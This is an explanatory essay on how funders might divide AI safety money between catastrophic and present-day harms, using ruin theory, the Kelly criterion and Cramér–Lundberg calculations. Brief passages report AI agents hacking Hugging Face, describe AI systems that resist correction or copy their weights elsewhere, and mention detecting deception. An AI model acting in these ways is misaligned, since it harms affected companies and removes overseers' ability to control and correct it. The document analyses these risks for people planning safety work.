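# Dividing safety resources between catastrophic and present-day AI risks with ruin theory and the Kelly criterion

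## The allocation problem and the two theories applied to it

Funders, companies and governments have limited budgets for AI safety and have to divide them between catastrophic risk and present-day harm. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or another loss on a civilizational scale. Present-day AI harm is the damage that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discrimination, cyberattacks or harm to users. The two are hard to compare because a catastrophe may never happen but would be irreversible, while present-day harms happen every day and society continues after each of them.

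Two mathematical theories deal with decisions somewhat like this one. Insurers can use ruin theory, a branch of actuarial science, to calculate their chance of going broke. The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing repeated bets so that the bettor's capital grows as fast as possible over the long run. "Ruin" here means reaching a state from which the process cannot continue, which is insolvency for an insurer and extinction or permanent collapse for humanity. Both theories distinguish ruin from ordinary losses, whereas a plain average of outcomes does not.

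In its simplest form, the allocation problem is how a funder should divide 100 units of spending between two programmes. The catastrophe programme pays for research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control. It lowers the chance of a disaster by some small amount that nobody can measure directly, and if no disaster occurs, the funder cannot tell whether the programme prevented one. The present-harm programme pays for audits of automated decisions, help for victims of AI-assisted fraud and similar work, and the funder can count at least some of the results within the year.

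The present-harm programme addresses serious harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe how the Dutch tax authority, using AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty. They also describe a health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the neediest patients but discriminated against Black patients. It used past spending to measure need, and hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients.

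### Who makes the decision, and with how much money

Grantmakers face the choice most openly. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its undated post from late 2026, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution, nearly matches the 2024 total. Some grants run for several years, so researchers will probably spend much less in 2026 than the amount committed.

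Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so it makes the same kind of choice across a wider range of causes. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, so AI safety accounts for about half. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls the original case for working on AI: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome." That is an argument from expected value, and much of the dispute over dividing a safety budget is about how far to trust such arguments.

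Spending on AI's present effects on society is harder to add up. The nearest philanthropic counterpart is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that the MacArthur Foundation and its partners announced in October 2025 with $500 million to spend over five years, or about $100 million a year. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists early recipients, including TechEquity, which works on economic harms from the technology industry, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. These figures don't establish that philanthropy spends ten times as much on catastrophe as on present harm, because Humanity AI also supports the arts and education, some of Coefficient Giving's grants make today's systems safer too, and neither sum includes what companies and regulators spend on combating fraud or discrimination.

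Company budgets are even harder to see, so outsiders rely on proxies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with spending on making systems more capable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publications instead. Neither proxy reliably measures spending, because a company may publish little of its safety work, and an engineer without "safety" in the job title may do a lot of it.

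Governments also make this decision, through regulators and the AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain and other countries have set up. Berger told Smith that these institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. Before dividing a budget, a society also has to decide how large it should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 1% would be about $300 billion, some 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

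People also cite totals for the whole field in political arguments. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks pointed to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the think tanks, nonprofits and futurists concerned with "AI doom". Such a total is little help in estimating annual spending unless readers know which years it covers and how much of it funders have already given rather than only expect to give.

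The sums may soon be much bigger. Berger roughly estimates that new philanthropy of all kinds could reach $40 billion a year if people enriched by the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI give away a tenth of their new charitable assets annually. But money may not be the scarcest resource. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this kind of grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. For some funders, then, it is better to treat the 100 units as hours of skilled staff time than as dollars.

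### Whether there is a choice to make

Some critics reject the question. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that debating whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. If that is right, even discussing the catastrophe programme sets back the present-harm programme.

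Brauner and Chan, who helped to organise the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI, call the choice between catastrophic and present-day risks a false dichotomy. They argue that both have the same causes: developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems without enough checks. Independent audits and public oversight of computing power would therefore help with both. An incident in July 2026 fits their argument. Over several days, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This was a cyberattack on a working company and also evidence about whether people can keep AI agents under control. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving, to help investigate.

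The overlap makes the allocation problem smaller, but Brauner and Chan concede that work on current harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk. For example, compensating a family that a tax authority wrongly accused and researching how to detect deception in a future system that might escape control are separate projects, and neither helps with the other's problem. A funder should credit a project that serves both ends with both benefits, and still needs a rule for dividing the remaining resources.

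### Expected value, compounding, hazard rates and absorbing boundaries

The usual rule starts from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one project has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a loss of 5,000 units, while another will certainly prevent a loss of 30. The first has an expected value of 50 units, so a funder following this rule picks it, even though it has a 99 in 100 chance of achieving nothing. This is sensible for someone who funds hundreds of unrelated projects, since the successes make up for the failures, but less obviously so for a risk that the world runs only once.

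Averages are also misleading when results compound, that is, when each period's gain or loss applies to whatever the previous period left. A fund of 100 that rises by 50% in good years and falls by 40% in bad ones, with equal chances, gains 5% a year on average. But one good year and one bad year, in either order, turn 100 into 90, and ten of each leave about 35. The average is still correct, but a few very lucky runs of good years raise it, and most funds never have one.

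Risks also accumulate over time. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. With a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is a little under 10% within ten years and about 63% within a century. The century figure is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only to the cases that have survived until then. A programme that lowers the rate permanently is therefore worth much more than one that lowers it for a single year, even if both lower it by the same amount in the first year.

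An absorbing boundary is a level that a process can reach but never leave. Suppose a gambler with three coins bets one coin at a time on a fair toss and plans to stop at ten. Zero is an absorbing boundary because a gambler with no coins cannot bet again. Since each toss is fair, the expected value of the gambler's holdings stays at three coins, but the gambler has a 70% chance of going broke. Human extinction is the extreme case of such a boundary, and it differs from even a very large loss because no later gain can offset it.

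### Ruin theory

Ruin theory began with insurers' worry that they could run out of money even if their premiums exceeded their claims on average. An insurer collects premiums at a steady rate but pays claims that arrive at random times and in random amounts. If it sets premiums somewhat above the average claim, it should profit over a long enough period, but a bad year can bankrupt it first. Suppose it holds a reserve of 50, takes in 110 a year and pays out 100 in an average year. One early year with claims of 170 leaves it 10 short, and it fails before it can earn later profits. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg took up this problem in his doctoral thesis of 1903, treating the company's claims as one random stream instead of studying policies one by one. In the 1930s the mathematician Harald Cramér made the theory rigorous. Actuaries can use their methods to calculate how the probability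 of ruin depends on the starting reserve, the margin in the premiums and the pattern of claims.

Ruin theory is attractive for catastrophic AI risk because it deals with the chance of hitting an absorbing boundary and shows that a process with good average prospects can still hit it. It also accounts for prevention, since fewer or smaller claims lower the chance of ruin. But the theory fits AI risk less well than it first appears to. An insurer can estimate future claims from thousands of past ones, but there are no past extinctions by AI to estimate from. Ruin is also less final for an insurer's customers, who can go to another insurer, than extinction would be for humanity.

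### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published his rule in 1956 in a paper on communication, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of sporting events over a private wire before the bookmakers stop taking bets. The wire is noisy, so some tips are wrong, and the gambler must decide how much to stake on each. Staking everything gives the highest expected value. If the tips are right 60% of the time and a correct bet doubles the stake, the average holding after ten such bets is about six times the starting capital. But in more than 99 cases out of 100 the gambler has nothing, because a single wrong tip loses everything. Staking nothing avoids this risk but earns nothing. Kelly proposed staking the fixed fraction of current capital that maximizes its long-run growth rate, and he showed that this maximum rate equals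 the rate at which the wire carries information.

The Kelly criterion seems to suit a risk that can end everything because it accounts for compounding. A gambler who follows it never stakes all their capital on a bet that might lose. This analogy is also imperfect, because Kelly's gambler chooses how much to stake and then bets repeatedly under the same conditions. A safety funder mostly does not choose how much of civilization is at stake, but can pay to change the odds, perhaps only for a short time.

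### Where the two theories part

Ruin theory is used here to minimize the chance of failure and the Kelly criterion to maximize growth, and these aims can conflict. An insurer's surest way to avoid insolvency is to stop selling insurance, but then it has no purpose. A funder who cared only about avoiding ruin would give all 100 units to the catastrophe programme as long as each additional unit lowered the risk at all. Present-day harms would matter to that funder only if they made ruin more likely, for example by weakening the institutions a society needs to survive a shock. A funder who cared about growth would have a more direct reason to spend on reducing these harms, because fraud, discrimination and cyberattacks cause losses every year and those losses compound. That funder would accept some extra risk of catastrophe in exchange for enough growth, which may seem reckless to someone who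 puts survival first.

No published model appears to combine ruin theory and the Kelly criterion to divide a safety budget, so the application to AI has to draw on actuarial science, the mathematics of betting and investment, the economics of catastrophe, and research on AI risk. The funder with 100 units is an illustration. Most of the judgment is in combining the two theories. An insurer's reserve and a gambler's capital are both amounts of money, but someone has to decide what corresponds to each for a civilization, and the division of the budget can change with that decision.

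## Deciding which AI risks count as ruin

An insurer or a gambler is ruined when a single balance runs out. A civilization has no such balance, so anyone applying ruin theory or the Kelly criterion to AI first has to decide which losses it could never recover from and which would only set it back. If a funder counts every serious harm as ruin, neither theory can help them choose which harms to prioritize. If they count only sudden extinction, they may overlook harms that make a final collapse more likely.

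### What separates ruin from a very large loss

An AI risk counts as ruin if humanity could not recover from it, and the size of the harm does not reliably show whether it could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, and catastrophic if recovery remains possible. Its existential outcomes include extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. On this definition, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be ruin if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent dictatorship could be ruin even if it killed few people.

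Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, add that ruin is systemic and spreads through connected systems, whereas ordinary harm stays local and comes from independent causes. They apply these two criteria to society as a whole and leave individual gambles to individual preference. A present-day harm can therefore be final for its victim without being ruin for society. Some of the Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud may never recover, but the country continued to function. Their loss is no less serious for being "ordinary" in this technical sense, which means that planners can weigh it against other losses and later gains when they set a budget.

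Taleb and colleagues also draw a much stronger conclusion, which a funder can leave aside. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite and argue that policymakers should regard ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it, because even a small risk, repeated often enough, is almost sure to end in ruin. But this assumes the risk does not shrink over time, and the catastrophe programme exists to shrink it. Treating the harm as infinite also doesn't help a funder divide a budget, since it leads to the same choices as caring only about avoiding ruin.

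The related category in European law, "systemic risk", does not separate ruin from other losses either. The definition in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, whether or not the harm is permanent. Permanence does appear in the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company that signs the code has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines probably reflect how fast the authorities need to react, so they are a poor ranking of how bad the losses are.

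### Five questions for each risk

A funder can turn these criteria into a short procedure by asking five questions about each risk:

1. How often does the loss occur? Past cases give a usable rate for fraud, but the rate for something that has never happened has to come from judgment.
2. How much does one occurrence destroy? The funder needs one unit for the whole list, such as money or years of healthy life.
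3. Could society recover, and how long would that take? If the answer is "never", the risk is ruin.
4. Does the loss make another risk on the list more likely or more damaging?
5. How much would the next unit of money lower the risk? The size of a risk doesn't answer this. If no available project reduces a risk, it should get nothing, however terrible it is.

The fourth question identifies harms that society can survive but that raise the chance of ruin. These might be called contributors, and in ruin theory they are like drains on an insurer's reserve. The table applies the questions to seven AI risks. The answers are rough judgments for illustration, and a funder with better information should change them.

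| Risk | How often? | Severity of one occurrence | Can society recover? | Feeds other risks? | Does money lower it? | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Daily | Sometimes high for the victim, low for society | Yes | Weakly, by eroding trust | Yes, and funders can measure it | Ordinary loss |
| Discriminatory automated decisions | Daily, often unnoticed | High for the people affected | Yes, though some victims may not | Weakly, through distrust of institutions | Yes, through audits and redress | Ordinary loss |
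| Manipulation and false information | Daily | Low each time, larger in total | Usually | Strongly, by hampering the response to a crisis | Partly, but results are hard to measure | Contributor |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Occasionally | High | Usually | Strongly, by setting off failures elsewhere | Yes | Contributor |
| Mass displacement of workers | Gradual, extent unknown | Potentially very high | Uncertain | Strongly, through instability and loss of human influence | Mainly by softening the effects | Contributor, possibly ruin |
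| AI-assisted engineered pandemic | No known case | Potentially global | Probably, except in the worst cases | Strongly | Partly | Catastrophe, ruin at the extreme |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Never on a civilizational scale | Up to extinction | Possibly never | Strongly | Unknown | Ruin |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two routes to extinction in the literature, which correspond to the bottom two rows. The first is accident or misuse, especially with biological and chemical weapons. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The second is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could resist correction, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost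 any goal. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes loss of control as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, so only that row counts as ruin without qualification.

The row on workers shows why the question about money needs separate treatment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widely used AI could displace people from economically viable jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. This is hard to prevent at the source, which is capable AI that most people want. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A funder would therefore be paying for very different work from the technical research that addresses loss of control.

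The procedure is weakest where no single event marks the harm. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but it only includes incidents that someone noticed. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and acceptable, yet over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. Such harm leaves little trace, is hard to attribute to the assistant and takes long studies to measure. Li and colleagues offer the case as a hypothesis drawn from research on social media and do not claim that it happens with every system. A funder should mark such a risk as unknown, since an empty incident record is weak evidence that the harm is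 small.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

So far, the table mostly treats ruin as a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

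The two paths differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source with access to almost every system, and each gain in power would help it gain more. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each disturb one area, such as elections, labour markets or computer security. These disturbances spread along particular connections and amplify one another. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to make matters worse.

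Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have polluted public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and unrest follows. Because people no longer agree on what is true, governments cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars. The same attack might have been a terrible but temporary disaster if markets had been working and institutions had been trusted.

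A present-day harm can contribute to ruin without being ruin itself. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), which is critical of the focus on extinction, recommends a formula from hazard analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Disinformation and economic instability raise vulnerability, and therefore risk, even if hazard and exposure stay the same.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a budget. Suppose there is a 10% chance per decade of an attack on the scale of Kasirzadeh's, and that 1% of such attacks would lead to permanent collapse in a resilient society and 3% in a weakened one. The chance of ruin by this route is then 0.1% per decade for the resilient society and 0.3% for the weakened one. A programme that restored half of the lost resilience would reduce the 0.3% to 0.2%, and so would a security programme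 that prevented a third of the attacks. If the two programmes cost the same, they are equally good at preventing ruin, and the choice depends on which does more good in the meantime.

Nobody has measured the figures that this calculation needs. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still lack thresholds for dangerous accumulation and methods for calculating how smaller risks combine. The argument that a collapse would be permanent is also weak. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity ending by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but most economies recovered from it, so it does little to support the claim of permanence.

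Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario includes only feedback that reinforces the danger and leaves out people who organise, resist and change course. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries. Still, the calculation depends heavily on how well people push back. If voters and institutions do so effectively as harms mount, the weakened society might face a 1.2% chance of collapse after an attack instead of 3%, and most of the case for treating present-day harms as contributors would disappear. However, Jedlička does not assume that pushback would be peaceful, and argues that conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI could itself cause a major disruption.

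*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the accumulative argument to claim that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could cascade into catastrophe. Perhaps they could, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any serious social problem. Before counting such a harm as ruin, a funder could reasonably ask for a specific triggering event, a mechanism by which the harm makes that event worse, and at least a rough range for how much worse. A harm that fails this test still counts in full as an ordinary loss.

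### Measures that serve both ends

Some measures reduce both ordinary losses and the chance of ruin. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because attacks already cost companies and public services money, and an attack on power grids is the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But a funder should assess different kinds of cybersecurity separately, because they reduce different risks. Teaching people to recognise scams mostly reduces fraud. Protecting a developer's model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, mostly guards against someone stealing a dangerous model or the model copying itself elsewhere. Hardening hospitals and electricity networks does a good deal to reduce both ordinary losses and the chance of ruin.

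Information integrity, meaning people's ability to tell authentic material from fabrications, has a similar double use. Tools that trace an image's origin can expose a scam today and help the public trust an emergency broadcast during a crisis. The second benefit is more speculative, because it depends on whether distrust would really cripple the response. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that if people fear a superintelligent system would manipulate them into doing its bidding, the most obvious defence is to work on the AI-assisted social engineering that scammers already practise. This seems right for crude manipulation, but defences that work against scammers may fail against a much more capable system.

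A measure that reduces both ordinary loss and the chance of ruin can still be a worse choice than splitting the money between two measures that each do only one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each unit spent on fraud prevention saves four units of ordinary loss, and each unit spent on control research lowers the chance of ruin by two in a million. Splitting one unit equally between them would save two units of loss and lower the chance of ruin by one in a million. A unit spent on grid security lowers the chance of ruin by the same amount but saves three units of loss, so it is better than the split, however much ordinary loss the funder thinks a one-in-a-million chance of ruin is worth. If grid security saved only one and a half units of loss, the split would be better.

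Some measures help one programme and hurt the other. Richards and colleagues note that limits on the open release of AI models make sense for someone worried about losing control of them, but could hinder transparency rules or efforts to prevent monopolies. In such cases the funder has to subtract the harm to one programme from the benefit to the other.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

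Talk of extinction might also do less direct damage if, as Lennard argues, it draws attention away from present harms. Richards and colleagues give the fullest account of how this would happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funding has to follow priorities. People also have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate tends to gather around one subject. Their essay gives a mechanism and examples but no measurements. They think research on extinction should continue, but not as a global priority on the level of pandemics or nuclear war.

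Jecker and colleagues agree that attention to extinction crowds out more immediate problems. They add that AI companies have a conflict of interest when their leaders set the terms of the ethical debate, because the companies profit from AI. They also report that William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, concedes that concern for the distant future can justify moving resources away from today's poor. His concession concerns money as well as media attention. Even so, Jecker and colleagues end by proposing a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other problems. The critics therefore mostly dispute how much of the budget should go to preventing extinction, and that dispute depends partly on how likely they think extinction is.

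Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

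The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale, compared with reading none.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
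| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the figures for immediate harm is negative, though all of them should be if the headlines distracted people. That drop, of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Both increases in the top row and the February increase of 0.18 for immediate harm remained significant after the same adjustment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

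This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who worries more about extinction automatically worries less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people using a rating scale can call every problem serious, while a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulators still open.

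Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs may exist. They point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and to the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Drawing on a 2023 review of attention data, they add that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as extinction became a prominent topic, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. Both sides of the debate have conflicts of interest, since one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and one of the *Noema* authors is a vice president at Google.

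The search figures can't show how much interest present harms would have attracted if nobody had been discussing extinction. ChatGPT's release raised interest in all AI topics, which could have hidden a modest diversion of attention. The funding evidence, the only part of this research that deals with money, has the same gap, since grants that continued might otherwise have grown faster. Coefficient Giving and the Humanity AI coalition have both since committed large new sums. To find out whether one commitment came at the other's expense, researchers would have to follow individual funders' grants over time and compare funders who took up extinction risk with similar funders who did not.

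A funder who has already set aside 100 units faces a trade-off whatever surveys find, because a unit spent on one programme is not available for the other. The dispute over distraction matters only for how other people respond. If each unit spent on the catastrophe programme led other funders to withdraw a fifth of a unit from work on present harms, the funder should subtract the good that fifth would have done from the programme's benefit. If the spending instead drew new money into AI safety of all kinds, the funder should count that as a benefit. Existing studies don't establish the size or even the direction of this effect, so zero is a reasonable starting value until someone examines the grant records.

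## Computing the probability of ruin and the effect of prevention

After deciding which AI harms count as ruin, a funder needs to estimate how likely ruin is and how far a given amount of spending would lower that chance. The standard tool is the Cramér–Lundberg model of an insurance company, which came out of the work of the two Swedes who founded ruin theory. Its simplest version can be worked out on a pocket calculator. The model has to be adapted to apply to a civilization, and part of it stops working for the worst AI risks.

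### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The insurer starts with a reserve u and earns premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and the average claim costs μ. At time t the insurer's surplus is

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

where S(t) stands for the total cost of all claims up to that time. The claims follow a Poisson process, which means that the chance of a claim next week is the same whether the last one came yesterday or ten years ago. Their sizes are also independent of one another. Ruin occurs the first time the surplus falls below zero, and the ruin probability ψ(u) is the chance that this ever happens.

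An actuary first checks the net profit condition, c > λμ, which requires income to exceed the average cost of claims. If it fails, ruin is certain however large the reserve. This is true even if income exactly equals average claims, because a surplus with no upward drift keeps fluctuating and eventually falls below zero. If the condition holds, the surplus tends to grow, and most of the risk of ruin comes early, before the reserve has built up.

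Lundberg found a simple ceiling on the remaining danger:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

The adjustment coefficient, R, measures how much protection each unit of reserve provides. It is the positive solution of the equation λ + cR = λE[e^(RX)], where X is the size of a claim and E denotes an average. With this R, the average of e^(−RU(t)) stays at its starting value, e^(−Ru), over time. When the insurer goes broke, e^(−RU(t)) is more than 1 because the surplus is negative. The chance of ruin is therefore at most e^(−Ru), since otherwise the ruined cases alone would push the average above its starting value.

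### A worked example

The calculation becomes exact if claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks by the same factor with each additional unit. Then R = 1/μ − λ/c, and

ψ(u) = (λμ/c) × e^(−Ru)

Suppose an insurer faces one claim a year on average, with a mean cost of 1, earns 1.2 a year and holds a reserve of 10. Then R is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.167. Lundberg's upper bound on the probability of ruin is e^(−1.67), about 0.189, and multiplying it by λμ/c, which is 0.833, gives the exact probability of about 0.157. The insurer has nearly a one in six chance of going broke at some point, even though its reserve covers ten years of average claims and it earns 20% more than it pays out on average.

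*Optimal prevention strategies in the classical risk model* (Gauchon, Loisel and colleagues, 2020) adds the option of paying to make claims less frequent. A health insurer, for example, might fund a programme that keeps its customers well. If prevention in the example costs 0.05 a year and cuts the claim rate from 1 to 0.9, income after paying for prevention falls to 1.15, but R rises to about 0.217 and the ruin probability drops to about 0.089. To get the same protection by saving instead, the insurer would need another 3.4 in reserve, enough to pay for 68 years of prevention.

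| Case | Claims per year | Income after prevention | Reserve | Chance of ever going broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 15.7% |
| Prevention that cuts claims by 10% | 0.9 | 1.15 | 10 | 8.9% |
| Prevention that cuts claims by 3% | 0.97 | 1.15 | 10 | 17.6% |
| No prevention, twice the reserve | 1 | 1.2 | 20 | 3.0% |

In the third row, a weak programme makes ruin more likely than having no programme, because the insurer pays for it every year and the benefit is too small to make up for the cost.

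### How much prevention to buy

Gauchon and colleagues prove a general rule that prevention makes sense as long as it cuts the claim rate by a larger proportion than it cuts income. In the example, the programme costs 0.05, about 4.2% of the insurer's income, so it has to prevent more than 4.2% of claims. It would be worthwhile if it prevented 10% of them, but not if it prevented only 3%.

The more surprising result is that the best amount to spend on prevention doesn't depend on the reserve, so an insurer close to bankruptcy should buy exactly as much as a rich one. The proof rescales time. If premiums and claims all came in twice as fast, the chance of ever going broke would stay the same. Prevention therefore affects that chance only through the insurer's income per claim, (c − p)/λ(p), where p is spending on prevention and λ(p) is the resulting claim rate. The insurer should choose the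 p that maximizes this ratio, which depends on neither the reserve nor the average size of a claim.

The level of prevention spending that minimizes the chance of ruin differs from the level that maximizes expected wealth. In one of the paper's examples, income is 10 a year, the average claim is 10, and prevention can lower the claim rate from 0.5 a year towards a floor of 0.25. For an insurer with a reserve of 10, the paper's formulas give an average gain of 5 a year and a 30% chance of ruin without prevention. Spending 0.92 a year on prevention gives the highest average gain, about 5.6, and lowers the chance of ruin to 21%. Spending 1.95 gives the lowest chance of ruin, just under 19%, but reduces the average gain to about 5.2. An insurer who wants safety above all should therefore spend about twice as much on prevention as one who wants the highest average gain, though the extra spending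 lowers the chance of ruin by only about two percentage points.

These results assume that each additional unit of money prevents fewer claims than the one before. Gauchon and colleagues also consider prevention that does nothing until spending reaches a minimum level. A smoker who cuts down from 30 cigarettes a day to 29 faces almost the same risk as before, and a weak health campaign may have just as little effect. The insurer then has to compare spending the best amount above the minimum with spending nothing, since any smaller amount is wasted. This could well apply to parts of AI safety research, where a team may need a certain amount of computing power before it can study the most capable systems. But the minimum applies to the whole field's spending, so a small funder doesn't have to reach it alone if others have already passed it.

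### Small claims and large ones

In the model so far, every claim comes from the same source. A safety funder's situation is closer to having two sources, one of frequent smaller harms and one of rare enormous ones. Gauchon, Loisel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal prevention of large risks with two types of claims*, study an insurer in this position whose prevention programme makes large claims rarer but doesn't affect small ones. Here prevention spending does depend on the reserve. Insurers with a surplus spend more on preventing large claims than insurers with none, provided that, for any threshold, amounts above it make up a greater share of the total cost of large claims than of small ones.

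The insurer in that model can't buy prevention for small claims, so the result doesn't directly show how to divide a budget between preventing small claims and preventing large ones. A calculation with invented numbers can show this. Suppose small claims arrive 0.8 times a year on average with a mean cost of 1, and large claims arrive once every 50 years on average with a mean cost of 10, both with exponentially distributed sizes. The insurer can afford only one of two equally expensive prevention programmes, and has an income of 1.2 a year after paying for either. The first programme prevents 10% of small claims and saves an average of 0.08 a year, while the second prevents a quarter of large claims and saves an average of 0.05.

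| Reserve | Chance of ever going broke if the insurer prevents small claims | Chance if it prevents large claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

An insurer with no reserve can go broke on any claim, large or small. Its ruin probability is average claims divided by income, so it should choose whichever programme saves more on average, as the expected-value rule recommends. With a reserve of 50, the insurer can easily absorb small claims, so large ones become the main threat. The ranking of the two programmes switches at a reserve a little above 5. An institution that can survive ordinary losses therefore has a reason to spend more on preventing extreme losses than their average cost would justify. The difference is modest here, though, and a cheaper or more effective programme for small claims would reverse the ranking.

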